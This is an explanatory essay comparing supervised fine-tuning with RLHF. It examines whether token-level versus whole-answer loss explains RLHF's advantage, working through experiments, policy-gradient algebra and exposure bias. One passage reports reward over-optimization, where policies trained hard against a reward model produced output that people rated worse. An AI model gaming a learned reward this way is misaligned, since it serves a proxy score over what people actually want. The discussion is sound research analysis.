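# Does loss granularity explain why preference-based reinforcement learning outperforms supervised fine-tuning?

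## The performance gap and the claim about its cause

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it on a huge collection of web pages, books and code, a stage called pretraining. The pretrained model can continue almost any passage but does not reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may write an answer or more questions, because both follow questions on the web. Two kinds of further training turn such a model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect examples of good answers and train the model to reproduce them. In preference-based reinforcement learning, usually known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own answers, a reward model built from human comparisons scores them, and training shifts the language model towards higher-scoring answers.

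People tend to prefer an RLHF model's answers to an SFT model's, and in one experiment they did so even though the SFT model was ten times as large. Researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that most of the gap comes from a difference in loss granularity, and little of it from reinforcement learning itself. The loss is the number that training tries to make small, and its granularity is the unit of text to which the training signal applies. SFT grades the model on one token (roughly a word) at a time, while RLHF grades a finished answer.

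### How supervised fine-tuning works

A token is a unit of text that a language model processes or produces, such as a common word, a fragment of a rare one or a punctuation mark. Given a prompt and any text generated so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a special end token.

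Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining, but on a smaller and better collection of text. Suppose a prompt asks when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, and the example answer reads "The bridge opened in 1932." At each position in the answer, the model receives the prompt and the example's earlier tokens, and produces probabilities for the next token. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token in the example, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Training adds up these losses over the answer and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the total.

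During SFT, the model predicts the continuation of someone else's text, but in use it has to continue its own, a mismatch known as exposure bias. The loss also ignores meaning. If the reference answer begins with "The", a model likely to begin "It opened in 1932" is penalized at the first word, even though its answer would be just as good. A low probability on "1932" also adds as much to the loss as an equally low probability on "The", though only "1932" carries the fact the user asked for.

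### How RLHF works

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents RLHF as a three-stage pipeline that begins with SFT on demonstrations, and adds that developers now repeat the stages, refreshing comparisons and reward models as they go. RLHF therefore normally includes SFT, so a comparison of the two is between a model that stopped after SFT and one that continued through the later stages.

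In the next stage, reward modeling, the SFT model writes several answers to a prompt, and people say which they prefer. Developers then train a reward model, typically a copy of the SFT model with a new output layer, to produce a single score for a prompt and a whole answer. Only differences between scores have meaning. If answer A scores one point above answer B, the reward model predicts that a person would choose A about 73% of the time. A two-point difference raises this to about 88%. Training brings these predictions as close as possible to the choices people made.

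The last stage of the pipeline is reinforcement learning. The language model, now called the policy, writes an answer to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm, which in the early work was proximal policy optimization (PPO), then makes similar answers more or less likely depending on the score. The reward model replaces the human labelers in this loop, but it is an imperfect substitute. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained policies to optimize one reward model to increasing degrees and asked labelers to judge the output. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preference.

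The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a prompt x and an answer y, training maximizes

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)]

where r is the reward model's score, π(y | x) the probability of the answer under the policy, π_SFT(y | x) its probability under the SFT model, and β a number that sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become much likelier than it was after SFT needs a correspondingly higher score to be worth it. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the term. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one favourite answer, and it keeps the policy's writing close to the kind of text on which the reward model learned to judge.

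### The gap in two founding experiments

Both of the experiments that established the gap came from OpenAI, and both used a reward learned from human preferences.

Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts. Many Reddit users add a short summary, headed "TL;DR", to a long post, and after filtering the team had 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. The SFT baseline learned from these user-written summaries. For RLHF, the team hired and coached labelers, collected 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries, fitted reward models to them, and ran PPO starting from the SFT model. Labelers then compared each model's summaries with the posters' own. They preferred the summaries of an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters 61% of the time, and those of an SFT model ten times as large 43% of the time.

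The RLHF models wrote longer summaries, and for models with 6.7 billion parameters, Stiennon and colleagues attributed about a third of the gap to length. The quality of the example summaries raises a larger doubt. A model that imitated the posters perfectly would score about 50% against them, so 43% is not far from the best that plain imitation could have done. Similarly, on a seven-point scale, labelers gave full marks to 23% of the posters' summaries, 20% of the 6.7-billion-parameter SFT model's and 45% of the RLHF model's. Most of the gap was therefore between what Reddit users wrote and what the labelers liked, and a token-level loss on better summaries might have closed a good part of it. Stiennon and colleagues conceded that a fair comparison would have spent a similar amount of labeler time on writing high-quality demonstrations for SFT, which they could not afford.

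Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, went some way towards repairing this. Their models, called InstructGPT, answered all sorts of requests from OpenAI's customers. A team of about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for roughly 13,000 prompts, and the SFT baseline learned from these, so here the examples did come from people hired to write good ones. Contractors also ranked between four and nine model answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, which gave the reward model between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. PPO then ran on 31,000 customer prompts with no human labels at all. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the SFT baseline, which had 175 billion parameters, 73.4% of the time, give or take 2 points. (The better-known result from the same paper, that a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat a model with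 175 billion, concerns the original GPT-3 without any fine-tuning. It has no bearing on SFT against RLHF.)

In that experiment, the SFT baseline's loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after one pass through the data, the standard sign that a model is memorizing its examples. Ouyang and colleagues continued for 16 passes because reward-model scores and human ratings kept improving. This counts against using token-level loss as a measure of quality. It also counts slightly against the claim that token-level loss causes the gap, since the improvement came from more training on that loss.

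The current gap is harder to put in one number because developers now mostly use both methods. In *Lecture 1* of a course on RLHF whose timeline runs to 2026, Nathan Lambert describes SFT as a necessary foundation and preference training as a layer on top. A growing share of the effort, he says, goes to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check replaces human preference. The lecture's most relevant comparison includes rejection sampling fine-tuning, which keeps the SFT loss but improves the data. Developers sample many answers from the model, keep those that the reward model scores highest, and train on them in the ordinary token-by-token way. Lambert compares this with PPO and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. In Lambert's judgment, reinforcement learning "generally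 wins, but evidence is mixed", and DPO gets about 80% or more of the final performance. These are a practitioner's estimates and deserve less weight than a measured win rate. Still, Ouyang and colleagues could report a clear 73-to-27 result, whereas the outcome is debated when SFT also uses a reward model and fresh answers.

### Where the hypothesis came from

The complaint about token-level training is older than the hypothesis. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that maximizing the likelihood of human text does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice among synonyms. They also noted that SFT imitates poor demonstrations along with good ones, and that models encounter text unlike their training data when they generate.

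Some of their measurements support the complaint. When labelers compared two summaries by RLHF models, the likelihood of each summary under the SFT models predicted the winner no more than half the time, while the reward model did so 62% of the time. Reward models also detected small changes with large consequences. When the team swapped the roles of the people in the posters' summaries, the larger reward model scored the correct version higher in 97.2% of cases. These results don't isolate the effect of granularity, though. Likelihood under an SFT model measures resemblance to Reddit users' summaries, so it may predict quality poorly because those summaries are a poor standard, not because of the loss's granularity.

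In early 2023, a user called alpha-meta asked on Reddit's machine learning forum why OpenAI used reinforcement learning when it could have trained on the human rankings with supervised learning. Another user, koolaidman123, replied with a theory heard "from ai2", the Allen Institute for AI, that "sft uses a token level loss, whereas rl loss takes the entire sentence". The user suggested that reinforcement learning may be no better in itself, and that next-token prediction may just be a worse task. The same user reported that researchers did not regard reinforcement learning as the critical component, and that the right training regime might one day bring supervised fine-tuning level with it. The attribution to the institute is hearsay, because the comment names no person or paper there.

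koolaidman123 also says, mistakenly, that OpenAI trained the SFT model on the top-ranked answers. If it had, SFT and RLHF would have drawn on the same human judgments, and the performance gap would have been much more direct evidence that the loss was the cause. But in the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT baseline on demonstrations written by contractors, and the ranked answers came mostly from models that had already been through SFT. Ouyang and colleagues mention imitating a subset of the comparison data only as an idea for later work.

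Lambert draws a contrast close to the one in the Reddit comment. SFT often teaches a model "to repeat specific token sequences", while preference training uses a contrastive loss "to modify completions as a whole". A contrastive loss also sets a better answer against a worse one, so Lambert's contrast includes two differences: the unit of judgment and the presence of bad answers to learn from.

The hypothesis can be tested through two predictions. If granularity is the cause, a method that judges whole answers without reinforcement learning should recover most of RLHF's advantage over SFT. Reinforcement learning that lost its whole-answer judgment but was otherwise unchanged should also lose most of that advantage. A good deal of money depends on the answer, because reinforcement learning can require a lot of computation. The reinforcement learning run for the 6.7-billion-parameter summarizer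 took about 320 GPU-days, and training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 4.9 for its SFT counterpart.

The terms "token-level" and "whole-answer" do not separate SFT from RLHF as neatly as the Reddit comment suggests. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) describes RLHF in two equally valid ways. In one, the whole answer is a single action with a single reward. In the other, each token is an action, the KL penalty applies at every step, and the reward model's score comes at the end. Ouyang and colleagues also applied their KL penalty to each token. RLHF therefore judges the quality of the whole answer but still updates the model through individual tokens.

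Judging whole answers is not obviously an advantage, either. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) treats it as a defect because the same score feeds into the update for every token, which does little to separate good tokens from bad ones and makes training unstable. Readers also often object to only part of an answer. Someone who finds "1923" in an otherwise fine answer about the bridge objects to one token, and a lower score for the whole answer conveys that only indirectly. A defender of the hypothesis therefore has to explain how a coarser signal produces a better model. They could reply that the coarse signal at least measures what matters, which is whether the answer is good. That may well be correct, but it attributes some of the improvement to what the score measures rather than to the size of the unit being scored.

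### Goldberg's rival explanations

In an April note, Yoav Goldberg (2023) considered the same puzzle and hardly mentioned granularity, except as a drawback of reinforcement learning, because one score at the end of a long answer is a weak signal. Goldberg counted any method that uses an external scoring function as reinforcement learning, regardless of the algorithm. The argument therefore supports giving a model feedback on its own answers, but doesn't establish whether using that feedback requires PPO.

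It begins with an argument from diversity, which is that there are many good ways to say the same thing and SFT penalizes all of them except the one in the example. This is essentially the granularity hypothesis, because a judge of whole answers can accept any good phrasing. Goldberg was never persuaded that this was a central issue, because supervised learning works so well in practice.

Goldberg took the argument from negative feedback more seriously. Demonstrations show a model only what to do, while a scoring function also lets it try something and learn that it was wrong. In learning theory, for example, a careless or hostile teacher who gives only positive examples can leave a learner with a false rule by withholding the examples that would refute it. If the learner can also ask the teacher about its guesses and gets truthful answers, it can discover the error.

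The argument that Goldberg considered decisive comes from a talk by John Schulman, then at OpenAI, and concerns questions of fact. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on the question about the bridge. If the model already learned the date in pretraining, SFT strengthens the link between the question and that knowledge, which is what the developer wants. If it didn't, SFT still pushes the model to produce a date, and the model may learn to state things it has no basis for. The developer cannot avoid such examples without knowing what the model knows. Scoring the model's own answers avoids this problem, because invented answers will mostly be wrong and score badly. Goldberg admitted that getting a model to say "I don't know" is hard under either method. A model that never says it can't be rewarded for it, so some SFT has to introduce the phrase first. The developer must then set the scores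 carefully, high for correct answers, fairly low for abstaining and strongly negative for errors, or the model may abstain too often.

If every answer were a single token, judging the token would be the same as judging the answer, so granularity could make no difference. The argument from diversity would apply only to synonyms. The arguments from negative feedback and from factual knowledge would still apply in full. SFT on "1932" would still teach a model that hasn't learned the date to guess, and a penalty for "1923" would still discourage guessing. If either effect accounts for much of the gap, granularity accounts for correspondingly less.

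The early experiments do not settle whether Goldberg is right. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3. But GPT-3 had no fine-tuning, and the comparison used tasks such as summarization, where the prompt supplies the facts. Goldberg's argument is about SFT on facts the model has to supply itself.

### Everything that changes at once

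Moving from SFT to RLHF changes at least six things together.

| | SFT | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of judgment | Each next token | The finished answer |
| Source of the text | People, writing in advance | The model in training |
| Negative examples | None | Answers with poor scores become less likely |
| Human data | Demonstrations | Demonstrations, then comparisons |
| Learned reward model | No part in the loss | Scores every sampled answer |
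| KL penalty | None | Holds the policy near the SFT model |

The hypothesis is that the difference in the top row causes the performance gap. But a win rate of 73.4% measures the combined effect of all six rows and anything else that differed in the experiment. For InstructGPT, the prompts also differed. Contractors wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 training prompts for SFT and customers wrote only 1,430, whereas all 31,144 prompts for reinforcement learning came from customers, as did the prompts in the final test. The RLHF model was therefore trained on far more of the kind of request that the labelers judged.

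A fair test changes one row and holds the others fixed. To isolate the effect of the human data, one would spend equal labeler time on demonstrations and on comparisons, which Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to do. To isolate the effect of granularity, one would keep the same answers, source of scores and KL penalty, and vary only whether the training signal applies to single tokens or to the whole answer.

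The same reasoning can also rule out a proposed cause. Readers of *on learning to summarize*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wondered why the 2020 summarization models had done better than those in an earlier OpenAI paper. One suggested the KL penalty. Another pointed out that the earlier work already had one, so the cause had to be something that had changed, such as better labels or bigger models.

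Stiennon and colleagues ran one comparison that comes close to this standard, though for a different purpose. They sampled many summaries of each post from an SFT model and kept the one that scored best, with no further training. In one version the score came from their reward model, and in another it came from ROUGE, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference. Both scores apply to whole summaries, and the candidates came from the same kind of source in both versions. Selecting by ROUGE stopped helping sooner, and at a substantially lower level of human preference. The comparison did not test a training loss, since it only selected among finished summaries, but it suggests that judging the whole answer is not enough by itself and that the choice of judge matters a great deal.

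Even clean experiments may not yield a single share of the performance gap for each factor, because the factors depend on one another. Fresh answers from the model are of little use without something to score them, and a reward model is useful mainly on answers that no person has labeled. Suppose that adding either one alone to SFT did nothing, but adding both closed the whole gap. Adding only the reward model to SFT would then suggest that it explains none of the gap, while removing only the reward model from RLHF would suggest that it explains all of it.

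## What token-level and sequence-level mean in the equations

The SFT loss on a whole answer is the sum of the losses on its tokens, and the reinforcement learning update is also a sum over tokens. Both methods can therefore be described as either token-level or sequence-level. Their equations differ in how much weight each answer gets and where the answers come from.

### The SFT loss on a whole answer

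A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for the individual tokens. For a prompt x and an answer y with tokens y₁ to y_T,

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y_<T)

where y_<t stands for all the tokens before position t. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log π(y | x) = Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

The right-hand side with its sign reversed is the SFT loss, and the left-hand side contains only the probability of the whole answer.

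A toy model with a two-token vocabulary, A and B, always writes two-token answers. It begins with A with probability 0.6. After A, it writes another A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. After B, it writes either token with probability 0.5. The probability that it writes AB is therefore 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. SFT on AB gives a loss of 0.51 on the first token and 1.20 on the second. The total, 1.71, is also the negative logarithm of 0.18.

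The sum accounts for the relations between tokens, because each token's probability depends on everything before it. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes pretraining, which uses the same loss, as bringing the model's distribution over whole texts as close as possible to that of the data. With enough examples, a flexible enough model would therefore write each complete answer as often as the people who wrote the examples did. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) calls the SFT loss a "sentence-level cross-entropy".

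### The policy gradient

Reinforcement learning tries to maximize the expected reward, which is the average score of the answers the model would write. If R(y) is the score of answer y, the expected reward on a prompt is

J = Σ_y π(y | x) R(y)

To increase J, training needs its gradient, written ∇J: for each of the model's weights, how fast J would rise if that weight rose. Only the probabilities depend on the weights, so the gradient is the sum of ∇π(y | x) R(y) over all possible answers. Nobody can compute that sum for a real model, because there are far too many answers. But the rule for differentiating a logarithm gives ∇π = π ∇log π, and the factor π turns the sum into an average over answers that the model itself writes:

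∇J = E[R(y) ∇log π(y | x)] = E[R(y) Σ_t ∇log π(y_t | x, y_<t)], with y sampled from π

REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, estimates this average from a handful of samples and moves the weights along each answer's gradient in proportion to its score. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the same derivation and reduces it to a few lines of code, which add up the answer's token log-probabilities, multiply the total by a number assigned to the answer and reverse the sign.

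The corresponding direction for SFT is

E[Σ_t ∇log π(y_t | x, y_<t)], with y taken from the examples

REINFORCE and SFT use the same sum over tokens. REINFORCE multiplies it by the reward R(y) and uses answers from the model, while SFT multiplies it by 1 and uses answers from demonstrators. Davis and Recht (2025) remark in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that most reinforcement learning on language models "looks like supervised learning", except that the model being trained generates the outputs.

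### Three meanings of granularity

The hypothesis about loss granularity treats three different units as one. One is the unit of summation, the piece of text whose log-probabilities training adds up. In both supervised fine-tuning and preference-based reinforcement learning, this unit is the token. Since the sum equals the log-probability of the whole answer, the unit could equally be called the answer in both methods.

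The unit of judgment is the piece of text that receives a quality score. In RLHF, this is the finished answer. SFT has no such unit, because every token of every example gets the same weight. Somebody judged quality only earlier, when deciding what to write or which examples to keep. PPO gives each token its own weight, using a value model that predicts the final score from each point in an answer. But the value model learns from scores of whole answers, so the unit of judgment is still the answer.

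Practical algorithms add corrections to REINFORCE, such as averaging the loss, and the effect of these corrections depends on whether they are applied per token or per sequence. Suppose a batch contains an answer of 10 tokens and another of 100. If the software divides the total loss by 110, every token counts equally, so the long answer contributes ten times as much as the short one. If it averages within each answer first, the answers count equally, so a token in the short answer counts ten times as much as a token in the long one. NVIDIA's documentation for a training library, *Loss functions in NeMo RL*, distinguishes token-level and sequence-level losses by this choice of divisor. Lambert points out that the policy gradient derivation contains no division by length, and adds in *Lecture 4* that the choice matters more than one would expect.

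Another correction, the importance ratio, is needed because developers often take several training steps on one batch, so the model changes after it has written the answers. They multiply each answer's contribution by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. For a whole answer, this ratio is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so it can become very large. If each of 500 tokens has become 1% more likely, the answer has become about 145 times as likely. Most algorithms therefore apply a separate ratio to each token. PPO also clips these ratios, which stops a token from contributing once its probability has moved far enough in the desired direction. Newer algorithms such as GSPO use one ratio for the whole answer.

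*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows when optimizing with separate token ratios approximates optimizing the score of the whole answer. If each token's ratio is 1 + δ for some small δ, the product of the ratios is approximately 1 plus the sum of the δs. This approximation requires the two models to be very close. With 500 tokens and ratios each 0.01% above 1, the sum and the product both give about 1.05. With ratios each 1% above 1, the sum gives 6 and the product about 145. The derivation does not depend on whether the score comes from human preferences or an automatic check.

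### A worked example

Suppose the toy model earns a reward of 1 for the correct answers, AB and BA, and 0 for AA and BB. It writes AB with probability 0.18 and BA with probability 0.20, so its expected reward is 0.38.

Consider first how each method changes the model's preference for starting with A. The relevant quantity is the logit of A, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. When the logit of A rises slightly, the log-probability of A rises at a rate of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the log-probability of B changes at a rate of −0.6. The policy gradient on this logit is

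0.18 × 0.4 − 0.20 × 0.6 = −0.048

Reinforcement learning therefore makes the model start with A less often. This is correct, because answers that start with A succeed 30% of the time, compared with 50% for answers that start with B.

SFT on AB alone pushes the logit in the opposite direction, at +0.4, because the example starts with A and the loss contains no information about BA. SFT on equal numbers of AB and BA gives the average of 0.4 and −0.6, which is −0.1. Adding the second example therefore corrects the direction here without changing the loss function. A wider range of examples can likewise ease the problem in Goldberg's argument from diversity.

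In rejection sampling fine-tuning, AB and BA remain after selection in the ratio 18 to 20, so the expected push is −0.048 / 0.38, or about −0.126. The table also includes the logit of B as the second token after A. This logit rises under every method because AB is correct and AA is not.

| Training | Logit of A as first token | Logit of B after A |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on AB | +0.400 | +0.700 |
| SFT on AB and BA equally | −0.100 | +0.350 |
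| Rejection sampling fine-tuning | −0.126 | +0.332 |
| Policy gradient | −0.048 | +0.126 |

Both figures for rejection sampling fine-tuning are 1/0.38, or about 2.6, times those for the policy gradient, so the two methods update the model in the same direction. SFT on equal numbers of AB and BA updates it in a slightly different direction, because the model doesn't write AB and BA equally often.

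### Baselines and negative weights

In this version of REINFORCE, wrong answers have no effect, because their reward is 0. In practice, algorithms usually subtract a baseline, such as the average reward on the prompt, and weight each answer by the difference. With a baseline of 0.38, correct answers get a weight of 0.62 and wrong ones −0.38, so training now actively pushes AA down. That looks like a new source of information, but on average it changes nothing. For the logit of B after A, the gradient becomes

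0.18 × 0.62 × 0.7 + 0.42 × (−0.38) × (−0.3) = 0.078 + 0.048 = 0.126

which is the same as before. The correct answer AB contributes less than it did, and AA makes up the difference. The result holds for any baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled answer. Subtracting a constant b changes the expected gradient by b times the sum of ∇π(y | x) over all answers, and that sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. An increase for the right answers has to come from the wrong ones, whether or not training mentions them.

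The baseline does reduce the gradient's variance across sampled answers, from 0.072 to 0.023 for this logit. It can also turn REINFORCE into a comparison between answers. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) considers two answers to one prompt, with each answer's reward serving as the baseline for the other. Training then raises the log-probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one by the same amount, in proportion to the difference in reward. An ordinary policy gradient can therefore produce the contrast between good and bad answers that Lambert sees in preference training, without a change in the expected update.

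### Rejection sampling fine-tuning as reinforcement learning

The match between rejection sampling and the policy gradient in the table is general. If p is the model's probability of a correct answer to a prompt, then

∇log p = ∇p / p = E[∇log π(y | x), given that y is correct]

The right-hand side is the expected SFT gradient on correct answers that the model wrote, and ∇p is the policy gradient for a reward of 0 or 1. Davis and Recht conclude that rejection sampling maximizes the logarithm of the success probability, while REINFORCE maximizes the probability itself. *RL's Razor* (2025) also proves that a policy gradient step with a 0/1 reward amounts to rejection sampling followed by a likelihood step. On average, sampling fresh answers, discarding the wrong ones and taking a single SFT step changes the model in the same direction as a reinforcement learning step, but by a different amount.

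These results fit an automatic check better than a reward model. If the developer keeps every answer that the reward model scores above a fixed threshold, the filter acts as a 0/1 reward and the algebra applies to that reward. But REINFORCE on the original scores would also distinguish an adequate answer from an excellent one. And if the developer keeps the best of several answers, as RLHF pipelines often do, whether an answer is kept also depends on the other answers, so the formula no longer applies exactly.

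The factor 1/p also differs between prompts. Relative to a prompt with a 50% success rate, a prompt with a 5% success rate gets ten times as much weight under rejection sampling as under REINFORCE. If the gradients for the two prompts point in different directions, the combined update can have a different direction under each method, as *SERA* (2026) shows. However, few developers can sample enough answers to apply the full factor. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) proves that averaging over the successes among N samples, and skipping prompts without any, gives an expected factor of [1 − (1 − p)^N] / p. With one sample, the factor is 1 and the method is exactly REINFORCE. With four samples and a success rate of 1%, the factor is 3.9 instead of 100.

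Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer one scaling over another, since a sufficiently flexible model that reached the optimum would answer everything correctly under all of them. Tajwar and colleagues found a large difference during training. They trained a small model to solve mazes, checking its paths automatically, and compared their own method, which divides by the number of successes and subtracts a baseline, with a version of REINFORCE that does not rescale prompts. Their method did better with 4 attempts per maze than REINFORCE did with 128. Both methods scored complete paths and used fresh samples, so the unit being scored cannot account for the difference.

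*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared rejection sampling fine-tuning with REINFORCE on mathematics problems, again with an automatic check. The average accuracy of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters rose from 23.6% to 52.3% with rejection sampling and to 53.9% with REINFORCE. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters rose from 13.1% to 25.9% with rejection sampling and to 24.2% with REINFORCE. The REINFORCE rewards were 1 and −1, which is a 0/1 reward doubled and shifted by a constant, and the shift does not change the expected gradient. By the algebra, the two methods should therefore give similar results, although the experiment reused batches and so did not exactly meet the conditions the algebra assumes. The ordinary SFT loss, applied to the model's own correct answers, produced nearly as much improvement as REINFORCE on the Qwen model and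 more on the Llama model.

### When wrong answers matter

Real training uses small samples, where negative weights can teach a model something that correct answers alone would not. Suppose the toy model writes four answers and gets AA three times and BA once. Rejection sampling trains only on BA, which contains no information about what should follow A. With the group's average reward of 0.25 as a baseline, each AA gets a weight of −0.25, and the logit of B after A rises by 0.056, even though the model has not yet written AB. (If all four answers are wrong, which happens about 15% of the time, neither method changes the model, because every reward is zero and so equals the average.) Something similar may explain another finding by Xiong and colleagues. Training only on correct answers at first improved accuracy faster than GRPO, a variant of REINFORCE that also uses wrong answers, but the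 model's output rapidly lost variety and GRPO eventually overtook it.

Reusing old answers changes what the baseline does, because the proof that it cancels assumes samples from the current model. Suppose training has raised the toy model's probability of B after A from 0.3 to 0.9 without changing the first token's probabilities. The correct gradient on the logit for B after A is now 0.054. The old answers, 42% of which are AA, give an estimate of 0.018 without a baseline and 0.155 with a baseline of 0.38. With the baseline, AA keeps pushing the logit up even as B becomes certain and the push from the successes fades to zero, so the logit grows without limit. This can't happen with fresh samples, because AA disappears from the data once the model stops writing it.

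Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, observed this collapse in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on a fixed set of its own answers to grade-school mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Plain REINFORCE did well at first, but by the end most of the model's answers were degenerate. Training on the correct answers alone was stable but substantially less accurate than their own method, which keeps the wrong answers and reduces the weight of each as it becomes unlikely. That method worked best when correct answers made up only 10 to 20% of the effective training data. Including negative examples can therefore decide the outcome of training on old samples, even though it barely affects the average update on fresh ones.

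### The version that algebra rules out

The Reddit comment's contrast between a token-level loss and a whole-sentence loss is false if taken literally. Both methods add up the same token log-probabilities to get the log-probability of the answer, so the unit of summation cannot explain a gap between them.

The unit of judgment does differ, but the algebra narrows what it could explain. A score for the whole answer can be converted into scores for single tokens without changing the expected gradient. In the toy model, the chance of success is 0.38 before the first token, 0.30 after A and 0.50 after B. Scoring each first token by the change it makes gives A −0.08 and B +0.12, and the gradient on the logit of A is then

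0.6 × (−0.08) × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.12 × (−0.6) = −0.048

exactly as before. Lambert, in *Lecture 3*, lists this kind of score, the advantage, among several weights that leave the expected gradient unbiased and differ mainly in how noisy they make it. In real models nobody knows these chances exactly, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the assignment of credit to single tokens as an unsolved problem. But if they were known, judging tokens would be at least as good as judging answers, provided that the token scores measured each token's effect on the success of the answer.

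It is still unclear whether the improvement comes from scoring answers by their quality, rather than only by their agreement with an example, as in SFT, or from other simultaneous changes, especially training on the model's own fresh answers. Algebra can't settle this, or show how much it matters whether the adjustment is made per token or per sequence in a long training run, where the ratios drift away from 1.

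## Exposure bias: training on correct text, generating from one's own

SFT trains a model on text that people wrote, and RLHF trains it on text the model wrote. This difference could explain the performance gap even if granularity had no effect.

### A mismatch of prefixes

During SFT, the model always predicts the next token from the example's earlier tokens, a practice called teacher forcing. In use, it has to continue from its own text. If it has written "The bridge opened in 1923", it must continue from those words, even though no correct example contains them.

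In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato et al. (2015) called this mismatch exposure bias and listed it separately from a second drawback, that the loss applies to single words while evaluation applies to whole outputs. A method can fix one of these problems without fixing the other.

| | Prefixes from stored text | Prefixes from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level loss | SFT | Data as demonstrator, on-policy distillation |
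| Sequence-level loss | DPO | MIXER, RLHF |

Data as demonstrator replaces some of the correct words in the prefix with the model's predictions and keeps the word-level loss. On-policy distillation has a stronger model grade each token of the weaker model's own answers. Both methods reduce or remove exposure bias without judging whole answers. DPO compares whole answers but computes every token's probability on a stored prefix, so it never trains the model on the mistakes it would make now. RLHF and MIXER, which Ranzato and colleagues proposed, change both the granularity of the loss (the rows of the table) and the source of the prefixes (the columns). Comparing SFT with RLHF therefore cannot separate the granularity hypothesis from exposure bias.

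Weighting can reduce the difference between the columns. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to stored text that the model itself would be likely to write. This brings the training prefixes closer to the model's own, but it can't supply prefixes that the stored text lacks.

Training on the model's own prefixes also requires a sensible target for each one. Data as demonstrator always uses the word at the same position in the reference. If the reference is "The bridge opened in 1932" and the model has written "It opened in", the target for the fourth word is another "in". Ranzato and colleagues pointed out this flaw and noted that finding the best next word after an arbitrary prefix is generally intractable. Scoring the finished answer avoids the problem, because a judge can rate an answer as bad without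 knowing which word should have come fourth. Judging whole answers may therefore help in practice by making it easy to train on the model's own text, even if scoring a larger unit has no advantage in itself.

### How one mistake can cost many

The standard analysis comes from imitation learning, in which a machine learns a task by copying an expert. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and the learner departs from the expert with average probability ε per step in the situations the expert encounters. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell that the learner's total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε.

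Take T = 100 steps and an error probability of ε = 0.001 per step. If a mistake has no effect on later steps, the expected number of wrong steps is Tε = 0.1. In the worst case, the first mistake leads the learner into unfamiliar states, where it gets every later step wrong. A mistake at the first step then results in 100 wrong steps, a mistake at the second results in 99, and so on, for an expected total of up to 0.001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1), or about 5. The general bound, T²ε, is 10.

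This growth can really happen. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. The expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)] / (4ε) + 1/2

which comes to 4.7 for the same T and ε. The formula describes a sequence in which one slip makes every later item wrong until a second slip happens to reverse it.

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) as a remedy. The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations. It then attempts the task, and the expert labels every situation it reaches with the action the expert would take. The learner retrains on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. The excess cost is now at most uTε, plus a constant, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1,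 the main term is back to 0.1. But if the expert cannot repair the damage, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before. Also, ε in this bound is the error on situations the learner reached, which may be harder than those the expert reached.

DAgger keeps a separate loss for each step and changes only where the training situations come from. If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, this change alone lowers the bound on how much worse the learner can do than the expert over T steps from order T² to order T.

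The quadratic bound also depends on summing a loss over every step. If an answer instead gets a single mark of 0 or 1, its loss is at most 1, however many mistakes it contains. The expected loss is then at most the probability of making any mistake, which is no more than Tε = 0.1 here, even for plain imitation.

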